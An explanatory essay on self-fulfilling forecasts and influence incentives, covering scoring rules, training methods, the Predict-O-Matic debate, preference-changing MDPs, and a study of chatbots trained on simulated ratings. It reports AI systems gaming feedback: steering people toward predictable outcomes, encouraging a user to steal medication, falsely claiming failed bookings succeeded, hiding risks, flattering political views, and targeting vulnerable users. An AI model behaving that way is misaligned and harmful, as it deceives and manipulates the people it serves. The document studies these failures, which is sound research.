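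One algorithm that meets this standard keeps a record of its past errors. For each number p it might announce next, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to errors on similar forecasts for similar people. The total is positive if forecasts like p have tended to be too low and negative if they have tended to be too high. The algorithm announces a number for which the total is zero. If none exists, it announces 1 when the totals are positive and 0 when they are negative. The next outcome then can't reinforce an existing bias.

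After n rounds, the forecaster has n slightly different forecasting rules, and it picks one at random for each new person. Its remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bias takes four times as much data. The totals vary continuously with p, so they have a zero for the same reason that g did in Brouwer's argument. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that people's reactions were continuous, whereas Perdomo assumes this only of the weights in the forecaster's own records.

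This generality has a drawback, as the threshold students show. A forecaster could announce 0.49 to about half of them and 0.50 to the rest. About half of the students would finish, so the forecasts would look right on average. But 80% of those who heard 0.49 would finish, compared with 20% of those who heard 0.50. The algorithm's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and those tests would not detect this difference, so the guarantee is of little use to a student who wants to know her own chance of finishing.

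Perdomo also assumes that an outcome depends on the announced number and on facts about the person that the forecast cannot change. Users can violate both parts of this assumption. Students who discovered that the assistant was choosing between 0.49 and 0.50 at random might stop treating the two numbers differently, which would change f. Students who skipped easy exercises to influence their forecasts would change the facts the assistant uses.

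Even under these assumptions, calibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, announcing p makes the true chance p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test of calibration, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always announcing 0, or always announcing 1, would miss the true chance by only 0.01 and give an average squared error of 0.01. Perdomo adds that the outcomes look as though they were drawn from the calibrated forecasts, so someone who saw only the record might think the forecaster had no influence.

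### Learning from people while changing them

Developers often test a system on some users before they release it to everyone, and both groups may react to its predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on the first group will work for the second. In the worst case, the test users fulfil the predictions and everyone else defies them. A navigation app would do well in testing and badly after release if its test users in San Francisco trusted it and drove as it predicted, but drivers in the rest of the Bay Area did the opposite.

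Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can perform outside its sample than on it. These limits rise with m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the number who change in response to the predictions. In ordinary machine learning, a larger sample brings such a limit towards zero, but here that happens only if m grows more slowly than n. If 3% of users always react, the limit does not approach zero, however many users the developer adds.

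Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training then changes those people's chances. Within 14 days, 1,816 people, or 3% of the sample, had changed in at least one recorded respect. Under the theory, the model's average loss in the wider population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3, with 95% confidence. Reactions account for 0.29 of this and ordinary sampling error for 0.01. This limit is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, and the real gap may be much smaller. They present the exercise only as an illustration because records of past predictions are usually unavailable.

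They advise keeping the first model, built before anyone had reacted, because it has the strongest guarantee. Data from later rounds can still help estimate how strongly people react. Maya's assistant could likewise learn the basic chance of finishing from students who heard no forecast, and estimate f from those who did hear one.

### Choosing between true forecasts

If Maya reacted according to the S-shaped curve, the assistant could truthfully tell her that she was certain to fail, that she had an even chance, or that she was certain to finish. All three forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. The even-chance forecast would have an average squared error of 0.25, and the other two would have an error of zero. Accuracy therefore gives the assistant no reason to prefer the forecast that leads Maya to finish over the one that leads her to fail.

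If an assistant simply keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast it starts with determines where it ends up. Suppose two groups of students both follow the S-shaped curve, but the assistant starts with a forecast of 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other. Repeated correction moves the first group towards certain failure and the second towards certain success. An auditor would eventually find that the forecasts were almost perfectly accurate for both groups, and might conclude that the groups had very different abilities.

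The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, applied it to beliefs that were false at first. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes arbitrary beliefs, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. He adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened. For example, a teacher who thinks a student is gifted may give her harder material and more encouragement. When she does well, both credit her talent and overlook the effect of the extra attention.

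Records of expectations and results can't easily distinguish a teacher whose expectations influenced students' results from one who was right all along. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers chose students at random, told their teachers that they had unusual potential, and compared their results with those of their classmates at the end of the year. An assistant could vary its forecasts at random to see whether students' results followed them, but this would mean discouraging some students on purpose.

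The choice between forecasts that would each come true can have much higher stakes. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. If the patient would have survived with treatment, a prediction of survival would also have come true.

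Fybish and Susnjak also summarise two views of such effects discussed by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the mitigation view, forecasters should model people's reactions and adjust their predictions to counteract them. On the appraisal view, a prediction's influence can be good. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because mitigation can give up benefits and appraisal can let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility. Adjusting for reactions doesn't avoid the problem when there are several fixed points, since the adjustment can lead to 0 as easily as to 1.

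Someone therefore has to choose on grounds other than accuracy, such as Maya's wish to finish. Perdomo notes that developers can build a preferred outcome into the loss, but then they are training the system to influence people as well as to predict them. The assistant could instead tell Maya that either forecast would come true if she believed it, and let her decide what to do.

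## Does rewarding accuracy teach a predictor to steer people?

If nobody decides which true forecast Maya should hear, the choice will depend on how the assistant was trained. Developers usually train predictive systems by rewarding accuracy. This seems safe only if the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, because otherwise the reward gives the system a reason to prefer some outcomes over others.

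### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 Abram Demski questioned this assumption in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story on the online forum LessWrong. The story's machine answers questions about the future and learns by comparing its answers with what happens. An intern points out that if it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy and push prices up, and if it predicts a fall, people will sell and push prices down. Either answer would be right, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine gives.

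Training rewards a predictor for being accurate. Because people act on its predictions, those predictions partly determine the outcomes being predicted. Some predictions lead people to behave more predictably than others, and the predictor will make fewer errors if it gives those. Training for accuracy could therefore teach it to make people more predictable, even though nobody intended that.

Other characters disagree. A mathematician replies that after each outcome, the learning procedure only adjusts the machine to be more like one that would have given the right answer. It never compares whole futures, and a series of such adjustments might go in circles forever. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expects, which would make the world less predictable. Demski did not mean any of the characters to be fully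 right. The intern is worried about what the objective rewards, which can differ from what training finds, the subject of the mathematician's reply, even for a single student.

### When the honest forecast scores worst

Under squared error, as the previous section showed, the one true forecast for Maya has the highest expected loss. Splitting the loss into two parts shows why:

expected loss = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)².

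The first part measures how unpredictable Maya is after hearing the forecast, and the second measures how false the forecast is.

| Forecast p | Maya's chance f(p) | Unpredictability | Falsehood | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If Maya's chance were the same whatever she heard, the first part would be constant and the assistant could reduce its loss only by being honest, which is what makes squared error a proper scoring rule. But Maya reacts to what she hears, so the assistant can also reduce its loss by making her more predictable.

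Using another proper scoring rule changes the numbers but does not remove the problem. The logarithmic rule, which developers use when they train language models to predict text, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that is certain and wrong. Under this rule, the best forecasts for Maya are about 0.84 and 0.16, which would make her true chances 0.70 and 0.30 respectively. The honest forecast again scores worse than either.

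The temptation doesn't depend on strong reactions. For squared error, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. Any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy this equation. Suppose another student has f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, so that the honest forecast is 0.6. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.675, which makes the true chance 0.6225. The assistant gains very little by this (the loss falls from 0.240 to 0.238), but an optimiser would still take it. The weaker version of Maya's function in the previous section, whose best forecast was honest, was a special case. Her fixed point was exactly ½, where the right-hand side of the equation is zero.

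Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with a slope below 1 and only that fixed point, for which some false forecast scores better than the fixed point. They also found that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that a fixed point strictly inside the range scores best is zero, because the influence of the forecast and the reward for more extreme outcomes would have to cancel exactly.

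### Limits on the error, and what they cost

For squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from ½. If a ten-point rise in the forecast moves a student's chance by at most two points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most ten points. In simulations with straight-line reaction functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reached this limit for every slope up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest gap shrinks because the forecast can't go beyond 0 or 1 and the student's chance follows it more closely.

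The assistant can have a large effect even when the gap between its forecast and the truth is small. If the steepest slope L is below 1, the forecast can be up to 1/(1 − L) times as far from the fixed point as it is from the truth. Maya's slope is 0.6, so this factor is 2.5. Announcing 1 overstates her chance by 0.2, but it is 0.5 above the honest forecast, which is the fixed point.

A developer might hope to design a scoring rule that removes the temptation. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes the chance is p. Every strictly proper rule corresponds to a G that curves upwards, and the condition above becomes

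p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

G′ measures the reward for shifting the outcome, and G″ measures how sharply the rule penalizes a misreport. The developer needs G″ to be much larger than G′ everywhere to keep the gap small. An exponential function such as G(p) = e^(60p) does this. Its ratio G′/G″ is always 1/60, so the assistant would tell Maya 0.525 and her true chance would be 0.515. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that rules of this kind can make the gap as small as the developer likes if there are only two outcomes and the developer knows a bound on the slope of f.

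The drawback is that this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. An error of a given size is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two in three as when it is one in two. A system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties are tiny. A human expert would have millions of dollars at stake on some forecasts and a few cents on others. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

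The rule also makes the assistant favor some true forecasts over others. For students who follow the S-shaped curve, whose fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, this exponential rule gives its highest score to the forecast that they are certain to finish. Its mirror image, e^(−60p), would also keep the assistant nearly honest with Maya, but it gives its highest score to the forecast that these students are certain to fail.

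With three outcomes, such as finishing on time, finishing late and dropping out, no choice of proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for all reaction functions with a given limit on their sensitivity. When the forecaster has little influence, the smallest gap that any rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes, scored by squared error. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. Real people may react much less than these random functions did. But advice from a chatbot can lead to far more than two outcomes, so the impossibility result is more relevant to it than the exponential rule.

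### The same reward with two ways of learning

All of this assumes a forecaster that knows how people react to its forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, but training may not produce such a forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson compare the results of different training methods that use the same score in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

Suppose the assistant announces p to many students like Maya, and after each result its developers adjust p by gradient descent, which changes p slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The usual calculation takes the result as given and measures how a slightly different forecast would have scored on it. If y is 1 for a student who finishes and 0 for one who doesn't, and η sets the step size, the forecast changes by 2η(y − p). On average that is 2η(f(p) − p), which is zero only at a fixed point. When the assistant announces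 1, 80% of students finish, so a forecast that starts there falls until it reaches 0.5, the forecast with the highest expected loss.

Now suppose the developers have the assistant try many forecasts, record the average score that follows each one, and give the best-scoring forecasts more often. The assistant will learn to forecast 0 or 1 rather than 0.5, because those forecasts score better. Policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, work this way. Neither requires a model of how forecasts affect students, because the scores already include that effect.

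The mathematician in Demski's story was therefore right about gradient descent on observed outcomes, and the intern was right about learning from total scores. The first method's calculation leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome, and through it on the score. Treutlein and Hudson call this omission a *stop-gradient*. They proved that sufficiently small steps of this kind converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. The same goal appears in *no-regret learning*, which compares a forecaster with the best that anyone could have done on the outcomes that actually occurred, so the forecaster gets no credit for bringing about outcomes that are easier to predict. Under some technical conditions, a forecaster does well by this standard exactly when the average gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities shrinks to zero.

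These results describe the pressure that training puts on forecasts, but they don't show what a large neural network will do in a new situation, where it may follow some other rule that happened to fit its training. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that developers can bring back the reward for influence without noticing. Developers who search for the training settings with the lowest total error over a long run will favour any that lead the system to make people predictable.

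### Learners that change their own future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown this happening in small simulations. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its inputs, such as its users. In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is present whenever the shift would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn to act on it, and hidden otherwise. A learner with too little data may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive.

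Researchers built two very simple problems, called unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal a predictor's incentive to influence what it predicts. In one, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That guess increases the learner's error now but reduces it in the next round. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing zero for both numbers.

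The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. An agent that defects gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The developers set the learning algorithm to optimize only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up current reward for future reward, which its training was supposed to prevent.

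Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though neither the loss nor the reward had changed. Some learners happened to make the sacrifice, scored well on the easier rounds that followed, and were therefore copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both increased the failure rate.

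Some populations failed even when replacement happened after every round, so selection over a long period was not the only cause. Another possible explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a single Q-learning agent, outside any population, that was designed to maximize only the current round's reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, so this design was not enough to make it ignore the future. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, it mostly received the rewards for cooperating after cooperation (0) and defecting after defection (−0.5), which made cooperation look better than it was.

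Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner in that copy. This cut failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was very small populations with very frequent replacement. With ten learners and replacement after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

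Context swapping did not work well in a third, more realistic simulation, in which a recommender chose which type of news article to put at the top of a page. The recommender's only task was to predict what users would click. Users became more interested in the topic of the top article, and they used the service more if the article suited them and less if it didn't. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

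Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to change, so the experiment is not evidence about real readers. It is better evidence about the training method, because they compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did, and above 60% it changed them more. A weak recommender may therefore pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail. A company that runs several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most accurate forecasts is also using a crude form of population-based training.

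### Does the predictor need a model of itself?

The learners in these simulations did not model their own effects. Demski's story had suggested a more deliberate process, in which a machine considers its possible answers and works out which ones would come true. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) doubted that a predictor would do this by default, because learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include an accurate forecasting device on someone's desk but not identify that device as the machine itself. Such a "dualist" predictor cannot check whether its answer will be self-fulfilling, because it doesn't have the answer until it has finished computing it.

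Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A dualist predictor would have to store its method of prediction twice, once for making forecasts and once as a description of the device on the desk, and a simpler model would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell replied that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people don't understand neurons merely because they have brains. Lukas Finnveden argued that the answer depends on the training data. If the system learns from what happens after it speaks, versions that allow for their own effects will make fewer errors, so training will favour them. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning than his design. Their disagreement was partly about which training method a developer would use.

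Maxwell had offered a prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could still go wrong. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, gives several, the simplest of which is repeated use. Suppose Maya's teacher asks the assistant for a forecast every morning and passes it on to her. The assistant's input includes yesterday's forecast only as something Maya has heard, and the assistant predicts how she will react. Over the days its forecasts approach 0.5, as they did under repeated correction, although it never represents itself as their source. Two predictors that don't represent themselves but receive each other's forecasts could together produce the same effect.

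In another of Maxwell's cases, the predictor believes that some other forecaster is always right. It imagines future events, including what that forecaster will say and how people will respond, and revises the story until its parts agree. They agree only when the forecast in the story is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true once people respond to it. Maxwell later acknowledged that the revisions might not always reach a fixed point, because repairing one part of the story can spoil another.

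Vanessa Kosoy described an even simpler predictor in a reply to Maxwell's first post. Applied to Maya's course, suppose the assistant tells each student either that she will finish or that she will drop out. Of the students told they will finish, 99% do, and all of those told they will drop out do so. The assistant assumes that its predictions have no effect, so it estimates the proportion of students who finish and predicts "finish" with that frequency. If it predicts "finish" for 90% of students, only 89.1% finish. It then lowers its estimate slightly, and even fewer finish the next time. Eventually it tells every student that she will drop out, and every student does. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two predictions is enough to make the class more predictable, even though the assistant never tried to make it so.

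A predictor can therefore steer people into a self-fulfilling forecast without a self-model. A self-model would let it compare where different answers lead and choose the one that scores best. Without that ability, the result depends on the starting point and on small asymmetries like the one in Kosoy's example. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a deliberate search because the system is not selecting outcomes to serve a goal, although the students in Kosoy's example would be no better off.

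### Predictors trained on old text

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote before the model existed. Its predictions could not have influenced that text, so there is no influence for either of the training methods compared by Treutlein and Hudson to act on. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ask what such a model will do when someone uses it to predict a future that its answer can affect.

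They treat a language model as a predictor of whatever it would observe, given its prompt. The world it predicts will often include people who consult predictive models, so it has to predict what those models will answer and how people will react. One of those models may be the model itself. It might avoid an endless chain of predictions by guessing roughly what the other models will answer, or look for an answer that will still be accurate after people react to it. Its training text was written before it could influence anything, so the text gives it no reason to account for its own influence. But the text also contains no case in which its forecast should have affected the outcome and didn't, so training doesn't teach it to ignore its influence either.

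Hudson and Treutlein's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls predictors that account for their own effect "consequence-aware" and those that ignore it "consequence-blind". Suppose the assistant learned only from records of students who had heard no forecast, one in five of whom finished. Both kinds of predictor would fit this data equally well, so the developer could not use the records to tell which kind she had. Once the assistant begins to advise Maya, a consequence-blind version might give her a 0.2 chance of finishing. A consequence-aware version might say 0.5 if it aims at the truth, or 1 if it aims at a good score. Hudson and Treutlein think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

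They are more hopeful about *myopia*, where a predictor treats each forecast separately and never sacrifices one to make later ones easier. A myopic predictor would not make the long-term investments that Krueger and colleagues tested for. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it could still gain on a single question by choosing an answer that makes itself very likely to come true. In their example, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, and investors sell in response. Each investor would prefer the market to rise, but anyone who expects a fall is better off selling first, so the forecast can come true even though it is obviously bad for them.

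Hubinger and colleagues argue that people's refusal to act on many bad forecasts may not protect them, because it also favours forecasts that merely look good to the people reading them. They add that a predictable future is not necessarily a desirable one, since in their bleakest example dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

Hubinger and colleagues describe what a capable predictor might do, not something they observed a model doing. They don't assume that language models generally try to maximise their accuracy, only that some plausibly could. They also note that the behaviour could appear even if training doesn't reward it. The training text includes many passages in which people work out how others will react to a forecast, and a model could imitate that reasoning when making its own forecasts.

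Later training data may also be less neutral than old text. If the next version of Maya's assistant is trained on records of students who heard this version's forecasts, those records will include results that the forecasts helped to cause. A model that has learned how students react to forecasts will fit the records better than one that has not. To apply that knowledge to its own output, the model would also have to predict that its next forecast will affect Maya as the earlier ones affected those students.

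## What happens when the agent can change what users want?

The predictors in the previous section were rewarded for accuracy, but many deployed systems are rewarded for pleasing people. A recommender system gets credit for clicks, and a chatbot gets credit for good ratings. A person's ratings depend on what she wants, which can change. Suppose Maya's assistant is rewarded based on her weekly ratings. She enrolled because she wanted to understand statistics, which is hard and sometimes unpleasant. The assistant could raise her ratings by teaching her well, or by persuading her that the certificate matters more than the understanding, in which case her high ratings would still be sincere.

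### A model with changing preferences

Engineers usually describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends on the present state and the action. The reward function never changes, so it is always clear what the agent should maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

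- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person, such as which lessons Maya has completed.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she judges the agent's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the agent's action. The agent's influence on the person enters the model here.
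- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give the agent for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and bringing about state sₜ₊₁.

The subscript on R means that two versions of Maya can judge the same lesson differently, and each can also judge what happens to the other. For example, Maya can object today to being talked out of her ambition, even if she would be content afterward.

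An interaction lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. A developer sets the agent's goal by choosing a utility function U(ξ), which scores a whole history ξ of states, cognitive states and actions. Choosing U means deciding whose judgements count, and the model leaves that decision open by design. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

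Making θ part of the state turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the engineer must still choose which version of the person each reward comes from. The obvious choice is the version present at the time, though that has its own problems.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob judge the system's actions as follows:

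| Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob would give at each moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because natural Bob judges it, and each later one earns 100, because influenced Bob does. Over H steps, always showing them is worth

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

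while doing nothing is worth 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows with every further step. A system that looks more than two steps ahead will therefore always turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps it scores 800, though natural Bob would have valued the same ten steps at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks do something similar, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Such a system has an influence incentive if it can get more clicks by changing what its users want.

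Defending this objective on the grounds that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist means assuming that the numbers are right, that rewards at different times can be added together, and that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Natural Bob could also protect himself by exaggerating his dislike of conspiracy theories. Over ten steps, he would have to value the first one at less than −800 to make doing nothing the better choice. But influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and neither would have a reason to stop.

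Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect natural Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system would keep him that way. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, it would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. In their more ordinary example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

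Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and give it a reward of −10 at every step. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one. An assistant that adds up his rewards as he experiences them will leave him alone. This second objective works well for Derek, although it fails in Bob's case.

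### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table's last column gives the result for Bob if he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please | Influenced |
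| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in bad preferences, and can make the person miserable later | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence | Left alone |
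| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits nothing except inaction | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm, and makes the system less capable | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still push people away from it | Depends on the choice |
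| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction | Left alone |

*ParetoUD* (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the paper's proposal for allowing good influence without having to define it. A policy passes if every version of the person expects it to be at least as good as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. Under this rule, a tutor could change Maya's tastes if both her current self and the self she might become approved of the result. For Bob, only inaction passes, because natural Bob prefers it to every alternative.

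Several of these objectives depend on knowing what the person would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues likewise define a policy as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. In one of their examples, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a simple feed ranked by votes would show it, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

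Most of the objectives leave Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that this is not enough to favour them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone while her AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. While tired, she gives a nudge −100 and inaction 10. Once energised, she gives nudges 100 and inaction −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Others would call the nudge paternalistic, but they would need a reason other than the numbers.

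### How far ahead the agent looks

A longer horizon gives an agent more ways to influence people, because some kinds of influence take many steps. It also gives the agent time to make up for influence that lowers reward at first, as it did with Bob at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change only once and cannot change back. An agent that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the change lets it get a higher long-run average reward than it could ever get otherwise. Any reward the agent loses by causing the change does not matter, because the loss happens once and the benefit lasts forever.

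This seems to support Krueger and colleagues' advice to keep systems from giving up present reward for future reward, but short horizons also create incentives of their own. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but makes users trust the recommender less afterward. A recommender that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will show ordinary news until the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

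A developer therefore cannot remove every influence incentive by choosing the right horizon. A longer horizon helps only if the influence eventually reduces the system's reward. Clickbait does, because users who notice it click less. Influenced Bob never complains, so a longer horizon only makes the problem worse in his case.

### Is acceptable help enough?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways despite having no agreed theory of how to help someone whose wishes are changing. AI assistants might do the same without any definition of the best possible help.

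This reply has considerable merit. Each failure in the table comes from a small invented case, which proves that an objective can go wrong but not that it often will. A human adviser would also know things about Bob and Diana that their numbers leave out, such as whether the system had deceived them and whether they would approve of how they had changed. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that DR-MDPs cannot directly express people's preferences about how their own preferences change. Some of the conflict between the objectives may therefore come from what the model omits.

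The reply is less useful to someone who has to train a system. Reinforcement learning works somewhat like a teacher who tries thousands of ways of talking to students and keeps whichever gets the best ratings, which a good teacher would not do. It needs a score, and it reinforces influence that raises that score whether or not anyone would call the influence acceptable. The developer would have to define "acceptable" in a form that training can use, and the more cautious objectives in the table are attempts to do so. Companies also have commercial reasons to choose scores that measure engagement rather than welfare.

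Training from human feedback, which developers use to turn text predictors into assistants, already raises this problem. People compare finished responses, so they judge each response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues think this training most resembles the final-reward objective, and suggest it could explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

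Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down. They trained the model on both and then began another round. The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings, spread over four settings:

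- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so. It told one pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling her employer's medication would be like taking a temporary loan.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool always failed. They could not see the failure, and they gave low ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
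- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their political views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

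The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Only the advice setting closely resembles Bob's case, because there the chatbot changes what users do and then benefits from the change. In the other settings it mostly exploits what users already want or cannot see. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person.

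### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. The chatbot could see notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

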